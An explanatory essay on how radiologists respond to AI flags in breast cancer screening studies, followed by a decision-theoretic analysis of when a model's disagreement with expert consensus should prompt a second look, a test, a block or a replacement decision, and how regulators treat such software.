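In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's four images independently. If both call them normal, the woman gets the all-clear. If either finds them suspicious, the two readers and a head radiologist discuss the case at a consensus conference. If they still find the images suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound, which may lead to a biopsy. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that of every 1,000 women, 118 had their case discussed at a conference, 42 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had breast cancer.

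Swedish practice is much the same. In Britain, some centres send only disagreements for a further opinion, called arbitration, while others send every proposed recall.

A recalled woman usually learns within weeks whether she has cancer. If the radiologists at the meeting dismiss her scan instead, she has no further test, so any cancer comes to light only when she develops symptoms before her next appointment (an interval cancer) or at the next screening, two or three years later. Because of this selective labels problem, only long follow-up can show whether they were right.

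### The German safety net

The PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It used a system made by Vara, a German company that employed some of the researchers. The system's training labels came from radiologists' reports and markings, biopsy results and later screening rounds, so it had learned from outcomes as well as expert opinion.

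The system tagged 57% of scans as "normal" and gave no opinion on most of the rest. It had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these scans without help. If they called one normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and they had to accept or reject the alert.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. Radiologists called 2,233 of these normal and so saw the alert. They accepted it for 1,077 scans and rejected it for 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of the recalled women had cancer, compared with about 15% of recalled women in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, although a second reader might have flagged some of them anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of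 the women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer.

Radiologists also disagreed with the system about scans it had tagged "normal". They sent 8,032 of these to a conference and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 95 women recalled, a much lower yield than the safety net's, but the safety net covered only the scans the system rated most suspicious.

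After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women in both groups. The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it to read the scans tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest, which made the AI group healthier overall. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%.

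To correct for this, the researchers compared scans with the same "normal" or "not normal" tag and the same pair of readers, giving most weight to those about equally likely to be read with or without AI. In a placebo comparison, where AI could have made no difference, this method produced a difference of 0.8%, close to the expected zero. The safety net's 204 cancers provide another rough check, since they amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, not far from the estimated gain of 1.0.

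More than half of that gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Some women with ductal carcinoma in situ would never have become ill, so finding it can lead to unnecessary treatment.

### One flag out of three in Stockholm

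ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, used AI as a third reader. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) is the main report of the trial. Two radiologists and an AI system from the South Korean company Lunit read each scan independently. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's score and markings in front of them. The trial found 269 cancers, 19 of which only the AI had flagged.

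In 2025, Dembrower's team published a second analysis, covering 54,991 women, of how the meeting treated flags from different sources. The recall rates and positive predictive values in the table come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* The last column is the recall rate multiplied by the positive predictive value.

| Who flagged the scan | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged scans |
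|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Women flagged by one radiologist were three times as likely to be recalled at the meeting as women flagged only by the AI, but among those recalled, the women flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. This looks like distrust of the AI, though selection could explain some of it. If only the most alarming of the AI's flags lead to recall, a large share of the women recalled will have cancer. The researchers also point out that the AI may respond to signs that are less obvious to radiologists, in which case a low recall rate needn't mean distrust.

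The meeting's strictness with women flagged only by the AI can't account for the whole difference in positive predictive value. In the worst case, the meeting would have recalled 142 of every 1,000 of these women, the same share as for women flagged by a lone radiologist, and none of the additional 96 would have had cancer. The positive predictive value would then have been 10 out of 142, or 7%, still twice the 3.4% for lone radiologists.

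Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) have since come close to carrying out this experiment in Germany. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, they used a different system, Transpara, as a third reader for 15,356 women. Their totals imply that 861 scans reached the meeting only because of the AI. Radiologists recalled 149 of these women (17%), and ten had cancer, a positive predictive value of 6.7%, which is about what the worst-case calculation predicts. That is 12 cancers per 1,000 AI-only flags, slightly more than Stockholm's ten, although the German radiologists recalled almost four times as large a share of those flagged. The comparison suggests that the Stockholm meeting may have missed fewer cancers than its low recall rate implies, but the two studies used different systems and included women of different ages, and ten cancers is a small number.

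Dembrower and colleagues still suspect that the meeting was biased. They think radiologists were "nudged towards a negative decision" on scans flagged only by the AI because they knew two colleagues had found nothing. But when only one radiologist had flagged a scan, those at the meeting knew that the other radiologist and the AI had found nothing, and they still recalled the woman more often than when only the AI had flagged it. To show that the meeting was wrong to dismiss the AI's flags, the researchers would need to know which of the dismissed women later developed cancer, and they planned a follow-up to find out.

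### Correct AI recalls that arbitrators overruled

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms and records from 50,000 women at two London centres, mostly from 2016. The researchers therefore did not have to wait to find out which women developed cancer within 39 months. They excluded scans that the AI could not process and a few incomplete records, which left 45,602 women.

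The researchers compared two ways of reading each scan. One used the two original human readers' opinions. The other kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second with a Google AI system's. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases, of which 3,449 had two human opinions and 5,283 had one human and one AI opinion. The table shows the share of women whom at least one reader flagged and the share whom the arbitrators decided to recall.

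| Women | Two people: flagged, then recalled | One person and AI: flagged, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 352 with cancer found at that screening | 100%, then 92.6% | 99.1%, then 92.3% |
| 136 with an interval cancer | 15.4%, then 5.9% | 32.4%, then 8.8% |
| 235 with cancer found at the next screening | 12.8%, then 5.5% | 34.0%, then 8.1% |
| 44,879 without cancer | 8.7%, then 3.5% | 11.8%, then 3.2% |

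Before arbitration, the person and the AI together had flagged about 70 more women with cancer than the two people had, but arbitration reduced the difference to about nine. It therefore removed most of the AI's advantage in detecting cancers that human readers had missed and that surfaced later.

The arbitrators overruled the AI's correct recalls of 93 women. Thirteen of these women had cancers that the programme found at that screening, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next round. But the AI had also recalled 3,124 healthy women whose cases went to arbitration, and the arbitrators overruled 2,307 of those recalls. They were therefore right about 96% of the 2,400 recalls they overruled. Recalling all 2,400 women would have meant about 25 unnecessary recalls for each woman with cancer.

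The AI was not clearly correct in all 93 cases. The researchers knew the cancer's position in 84 of them. In 48 of these, the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly, although in 20 of the 48 it had also marked harmless areas. In the other 36, it had marked only the wrong place, so an arbitrator who saw nothing suspicious there had good reason to reject the recall. In Stockholm, the AI had correctly located all 19 cancers that it alone had flagged. But radiologists had agreed at a meeting to investigate those cases, and they are more likely to agree when the AI marks something they can see.

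Earlier mammograms may also have misled the arbitrators. They had earlier images for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all the cases they settled with an AI opinion. Google's system did not use earlier images. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators may have felt reassured when the breast looked unchanged, or discounted the AI's opinion because they knew it had not made the comparison.

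Doctors might not have found every cancer even if the arbitrators had recalled all 93 women. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a Swiss study of interval cancers, reports that radiologists had noticed something and held a consensus conference at the previous screening in 26.1% of cases. In 13.5% of cases, they had investigated further without finding cancer. Radiologists at consensus meetings therefore sometimes dismiss correct suspicions raised by people as well as by AI, and further tests can miss a cancer that is still small.

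The arbitration results also show why simulations of AI screening should be read with caution. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same Google system, estimated that replacing the second reader with the system would raise cancer detection by 17.7%. When people arbitrated in the study by Warren and colleagues, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, an increase that could be due to chance. The two studies used different sets of mammograms, so arbitration may not explain the whole gap.

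Warren and colleagues estimate that replacing the second reader with AI would cut total reading time by about 40%, even with 53% more arbitrations. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and at the end of the study 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. More experience with AI might change how they respond to it.

### A unit that found no extra cancers

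The most negative result comes from an English screening unit run by the University Hospitals of Derby and Burton. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* reports that the unit ran an AI product in the background on 9,547 cases between December 2023 and March 2024. The AI flagged 13.6% of them, while the human readers recalled 3.2% after discussion. A group of readers reviewed the 1,135 cases that only the AI had flagged and recalled one woman, whose further tests were normal. The AI also missed eight of the 91 cancers the unit detected.

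This doesn't show that the other 1,134 women were healthy, because the unit did not call them back for tests. But the result is still surprising, because a unit of this size would have found about three extra cancers at the Stockholm rate per woman screened, and about six at the rate Lehnen and colleagues found. Another British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, found 11 cancers among 10,889 women in Aberdeen in addition to the 106 that routine screening found.

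The software probably accounts for much of the difference. Lunit's system flagged 5.7% of scans in Stockholm, less than half the rate in Derby and Burton. According to Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader*, the high rate probably arises because the AI was not trained to compare a scan with earlier ones. The missed cancers are less unusual, since eight of 91 is a slightly lower share than the 13 of 115 that Transpara missed in Germany.

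The reviewers' expectations may also have contributed. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is very rare, as the experiments on blood-cell images showed, and these reviewers had to go through hundreds of false alarms. Nobody can separate the two explanations without follow-up of the women whose cases the reviewers dismissed.

### When the AI marks nothing

Radiologists seem to resist the AI when it flags a possible cancer, but it can influence them strongly when it flags nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten experienced British readers to examine 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same scans with AI support. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the scans. The typical reader detected 71% of these cancers (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

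On the same scans, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers, who interpret this as less effort spent searching. But a fall of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

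False alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 healthy scans that the AI wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%). Both figures are low because the researchers chose difficult scans.

The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test, a far larger share than in the screening studies, so the test exaggerates how often a reader would meet such errors. It also used one company's software and readers with little experience of AI. The readers always worked without AI first, so another change between the two sessions could have contributed to the results.

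*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment that found an even larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions actually came from the experimenters, who first showed ten correct ones to build trust. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

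Radiologists in PRAIM, the German screening study, may have behaved the same way. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on scans with no tag. Among scans the system classified as normal, radiologists found about one cancer per 7,700 in the AI group and one per 4,300 in the group without AI. But these rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists chose which scans to read with AI.

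Large trials don't suggest that AI support makes radiologists miss more cancers overall. In MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Radiologists may find more cancers because the AI marked them than they miss because it didn't. The overall rate could still hide an increase in missed cancers of one type.

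The study by Lehnen and colleagues shows which types of cancer AI might miss. Transpara, the AI system, found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, a less common type that often distorts the breast tissue, while the average radiologist found seven. But four of the 13 cancers it missed overall were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and it gave one of those a score of only 2 out of 10. One of the two radiologists flagged that scan without knowing the score, which Lehnen and colleagues hid from both until the consensus meeting.

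## When a model's dissent should prevail over expert consensus

In the breast screening studies, radiologists always made the final decision. In the London study, they overruled 2,400 AI recalls, including 93 for women who had cancer. Whether radiologists should be able to overrule the AI depends on how often it is right when it disagrees with them, and on how much harm missed cancers and unnecessary recalls do.

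### The experts' case and the model's case

Few patients have a rare disease, so even an accurate model will raise many false alarms for each real case it finds. Experts also have information that the model lacks. A doctor may notice that a patient looks grey, or remember that the shadow on a scan is an old scar. Somebody also has to answer for the decision. A patient can ask a doctor to explain it, and a court can hold the doctor responsible. Finally, the same software can repeat a wrong dissent in hundreds of hospitals, which does more damage than one doctor's bad judgement.

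Experts who trained in the same way tend to miss the same patients, so their agreement can be weak evidence. A model can improve on their decisions only when it disagrees with them. If the experts can veto every dissent, they will probably reject those about patients whose signs they don't recognise, who are the patients they most need help with, and they may never discover the mistake. The need for accountability does not settle who should decide, because a hospital can answer for a rule that lets the model's dissent prevail, provided it chose the rule and monitors it, just as it answers for its laboratory equipment.

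I would not expect either argument to hold for every dissent. A blood test and an operation call for very different amounts of certainty.

### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that a dissent is right, *L* the loss from ignoring a correct dissent, and *C* the cost of acting on a wrong one. Ignoring the dissent has an expected loss of *pL*, and acting on it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

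*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a model reports a small tumour in the pancreas on a scan that three radiologists called normal, and the hospital could order a second, more detailed scan. Assume that an unnecessary scan does 1 unit of harm, through its cost and the worry it causes, and that failing to scan a patient who has a tumour does 100 units. The hospital should then order the scan even if the model is probably wrong, as long as the probability of a tumour is above 1/101, or about 1%.

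A surgeon could instead remove part of the pancreas straight away. Suppose an unnecessary operation does 60 units of harm and leaving a tumour in place does 100. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the probability of a tumour must exceed 60/160, or 37.5%, to justify operating. But if the patient can have the detailed scan within two weeks, ignoring the dissent for now only delays treatment by that long. If the delay does 2 units of harm, the threshold for operating immediately rises to 60/62, or about 97%.

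The scan also changes *p*. If the dissent had a 3% chance of being right before the scan, and the scan detects 90% of tumours and gives a false alarm in 3% of healthy patients, a positive result raises the chance of a tumour to 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.0291), or 48%. The original 3% was far too low to justify surgery, but 48% is above 37.5%, so an operation may now be justified.

By the same rule, overruling the AI's recalls as a group was the better choice for the London arbitrators only if one delayed cancer diagnosis does less harm than about 25 unnecessary recalls.

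### Why rarity makes a dissent less likely to be right

Rarity lowers *p* just as it lowers positive predictive value, and the effect is stronger for a dissent. What matters is how common the disease is among patients whom the experts have already cleared, and it is rarer among them than among patients in general. Bayes' rule gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [*s* / *f*],

where *r* is the share of cleared patients who have the disease, *s* is the share of those patients whom the model flags, and *f* is the share of healthy cleared patients whom it flags by mistake.

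Suppose radiologists have cleared 100,000 scans, 20 of which contain a tumour. The table shows how many of the model's dissents would be right under different assumptions.

| Missed tumours among 100,000 cleared scans | Model detects | Healthy scans flagged | Correct dissents | Wrong dissents | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2% | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| 200 | 90% | 2% | 180 | 1,996 | 8.3% |
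| 20 | 30% | 2% | 6 | 2,000 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 60% | 0.2% | 12 | 200 | 5.7% |

The model is equally accurate in the top two rows, but when missed tumours are rarer, its dissents fall just below the 1% threshold for a further scan. The model in the third row shares most of the radiologists' blind spots, so it finds few of the tumours they missed and its dissents are hardly worth pursuing. A developer who measured its sensitivity on all tumours, including the obvious ones, might never notice this weakness.

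One remedy, shown in the last row, is to have the model dissent only on the most suspicious scans. It then finds 12 tumours instead of 18, but each dissent is more than six times as likely to be right. The six patients whose tumours it no longer finds may well be the most atypical ones.

### Second looks, tests, blocks and replacements

People who argue about whether AI should overrule doctors often mean different things by "overrule." A hospital could allow a model's dissent to have any of four effects.

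| Power | What happens if the dissent is wrong | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt a second look | An expert loses a few minutes | The experts |
| Trigger a test | The patient has an unnecessary test | The experts, with new evidence |
| Block a decision | The patient waits, which may be dangerous | The experts, after a review |
| Replace the decision | The patient gets the wrong diagnosis or treatment | The model |

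The harm from a wrong dissent (*C*) usually increases down the table, so the threshold does too. But a second look may be less useful than its low *C* suggests, because the reviewers may reject a correct dissent. If they accept a correct dissent with probability *q*, the threshold becomes *C* / (*C* + *qL*). Suppose *C* is half a unit for a second look in the pancreas example. If the radiologists always accepted a correct dissent, the threshold would be about 0.5%. If they accepted only one in ten, it would be 0.5/10.5, or 4.8%, which is higher than the threshold for a detailed scan.

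A hospital could let certain dissents by a model trigger a cheap, safe test without anyone's permission and still leave the diagnosis to doctors. This seems to me the best answer to the complaint about vetoes. When experts share a blind spot, asking them to look at the same image again may achieve little, but a test gives them new evidence.

A block is most useful before an irreversible step, such as sending a patient home or starting an operation. It can do more harm the longer it lasts, so a hospital that lets a model block decisions needs someone available to review each block quickly. Replacing the experts' decision makes sense when *p* is high and no further test could settle the matter in time, but both conditions will seldom hold for a rare disease.

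### Dissent that reassures

Suppose instead that the radiologists suspect a tumour and the model calls the scan normal. Acting on this dissent means skipping the detailed scan. If the model is wrong, the patient has an undetected tumour, so *C* is 100. If the model is right and the radiologists ignore it, the patient has an unnecessary scan, so *L* is 1. The threshold is 100/101, or 99%, instead of 1%.

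The two thresholds add up to 100% because they express the same policy of scanning anyone with more than about a 1% chance of a tumour. Under that policy, a model's "normal" result has to be stronger evidence to rule out a scan when experts suspect a tumour. If 15% of the patients they suspect of having a tumour do have one, a "normal" result would have to be about 18 times as common among healthy patients as among those with tumours to bring the risk down to 1%. In the German screening study, one in 95 of the women recalled despite the AI's "normal" tag had cancer, so skipping those recalls would have been worthwhile only if a missed cancer did less harm than about 94 unnecessary recalls.

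A model's reassuring finding can justify a delay with much less certainty when the experts are planning something drastic. Suppose they want to operate and the model finds no tumour. Pausing for two weeks to do another scan causes 2 units of harm if the model is wrong and prevents 60 if it is right. The pause is therefore justified if the probability that the model is right exceeds 2/62, or about 3%. Cancelling the operation would require far more certainty, because a patient who did have a tumour would go untreated.

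### What should make a dissent more credible

A hospital can best estimate *p* from the record of the model's past dissents that concerned the same kind of patient and disagreed with the experts in the same direction. The model's overall accuracy is a poor substitute because most of it comes from cases on which the model and the experts agreed. To build this record, the hospital has to learn what happened to patients after experts dismissed the model's warning. It could follow these patients for long enough to see whether the warning was right, or offer a test to a random sample of them if the test is safe.

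The record has to be fairly long. Doctors will probably stop listening if 50 dissents in a row prove wrong, but the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, by the confidence interval formula used earlier. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 380 dissents, all of them wrong.

*p* should also rise if the model points to evidence that a person can check, such as an overlooked blood result or a spot on a scan, and the evidence holds up. It should fall if the expert looks at the spot and finds an old scar. A persuasive explanation is a weaker reason to raise *p*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explaining an AI's answer does not consistently prevent overreliance and sometimes increases people's trust in wrong answers. It also reports that people defer more to AI when its answer is harder to verify, although they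 should defer less.

A dissent deserves more weight if the model's errors are independent of the experts'. A model trained on biopsy results or deaths may have learned something that no panel knows. If a model trained to reproduce a panel's votes disagrees with a unanimous panel, it has most likely failed to copy them, although it may occasionally have avoided a mistake the panel made. Agreement among five experts is also harder to dismiss if they judged the case separately than if they followed the most senior person in the room.

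### How doctors weigh AI advice

All this assumes that someone sensibly combines the model's opinion with the experts'. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists do. Its August 2026 revision covers 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's probabilities. The AI, an academic model first described in 2019, used only the X-ray.

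The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%. That supports the argument that experts have useful information of their own, though the gain was small.

The average effect combined benefits and harms. The AI's advice helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. The advice also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but harmed those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled the disease out.

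Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined the two opinions:

ln(final odds) = 0.26 × ln(AI's evidence) + 0.88 × ln(own odds).

"AI's evidence" is the factor by which the AI's answer should multiply the odds of disease. For someone who weighed independent evidence correctly, 0.26 and 0.88 would both be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 10%, and the AI has independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 20. The correct new estimate is 69%, but the formula gives 24% for a typical radiologist. The radiologists' decisions implied that a false alarm was about half as bad as a miss, so they would recommend treatment or follow-up only when they put the chance of disease above about one third. A typical radiologist would therefore reject a dissent that should have been accepted.

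The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. If the AI usually gives 60% to X-rays that look this suspicious to the radiologist, the 30% is reassuring, even though it is above the 10% average. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

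The experiment can't show what radiologists should do when the AI is right and a whole panel of experts is wrong, because it used the averaged probabilities of five chest specialists as the correct answers. The results held up under several other ways of setting the standard, but all of them relied on radiologists' opinions. So the study shows that individual radiologists give too little weight to advice that would bring them closer to expert consensus.

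Because radiologists used the advice so badly, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its answer. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, made a similar argument with the cardiologist Eric Topol in a 2025 editorial. He described the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence", according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Separating the roles would protect radiologists from bad advice, but nobody would check whether the two disagree.

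Studies of language models have found the same failure to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, and the difference could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from 2026, cites a later trial that found a modest benefit from GPT-4, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors had training in using AI. It also found a sign of overreliance in its own results.

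Overreliance on AI advice is well documented. In a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, described in the medical education review, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds, not probability), while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging decisions, the odds of being misled were about a tenth as high for more advanced trainees as for less advanced ones. The size of that difference is very uncertain because the study involved only about 20 residents and used written descriptions instead of images. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that chatbots' fluent writing makes overreliance worse, but found no direct test of this.

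There is less evidence on rare diseases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a 2026 study, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases and then tried the same cases again with a language model's help. They did both rounds on the same day and could not consult reference works. The design therefore can't separate the model's contribution from the benefit of a second attempt, or show whether a textbook would have helped as much.

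Doctors can thus give AI advice too little weight in some settings and too much in others. The form of the advice may explain part of the difference. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability next to an image they could judge for themselves, while the radiologists who followed false mammogram suggestions saw a definite category from a product that had just been right ten times in a row. Leaving each doctor to decide how much weight to give the AI's dissent seems unwise. If the hospital set a threshold in advance for one kind of dissent and one kind of test, the decisions would at least be consistent, and the hospital could change the threshold as it recorded more cases.

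### What regulators and developers require

American rules mostly aim to keep the decision with the doctor. The FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes, and issued another version on 29 January. The current text, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not legally binding. It explains which programs escape regulation as medical devices under a 2016 law. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

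- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram;
- it works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or published studies;
- it supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it;
- it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she need not rely primarily on them.

The screening systems and the skin and X-ray classifiers fail the first condition, so they are devices. This makes them subject to FDA oversight but does not forbid their use. The guidance also treats software for urgent decisions as a device, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. For example, a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from routine data may be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours is not. An alert about a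 painless heart attack in an emergency department would probably be regulated too.

The FDA also expects unregulated programs to use information from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and consensus documents. This favours dissent that reminds doctors of something their profession already knows. The FDA would probably regulate a program as a device if it relied on a newly discovered warning sign, even if the sign had predicted deaths accurately. That seems reasonable for an unproven pattern, but it puts the burden of proof on models that could correct an error that experts share.

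The guidance warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and cites a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decisions. Its advice on independent review does not cover the opposite error, the neglect of good suggestions, which Agarwal and colleagues measured.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar emphasis. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. This duty does not yet apply, and Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the Commission proposed to postpone. The amendment has since been adopted. According to the law firm VdA, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated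 products from 2 August 2028. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* puts medical devices in the later group. Before the amendment passed, Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems already on the market by those dates might escape the rules permanently, because the law is not retroactive.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, a general language model, Anthropic asks the model to match its confidence to the evidence even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". Anthropic also tells Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, partly because a model that talks to so many people could have an outsized influence on their beliefs. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a related principle,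 that models should avoid pursuing an agenda to steer users and should help them make their own best decisions.

These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, so they are not evidence of how often a model's dissent is right. They mainly concern the mildest of the four powers. A chatbot may tell a patient that a doctor's diagnosis of indigestion doesn't fit the symptoms, but the patient still has to persuade someone to order the blood test.
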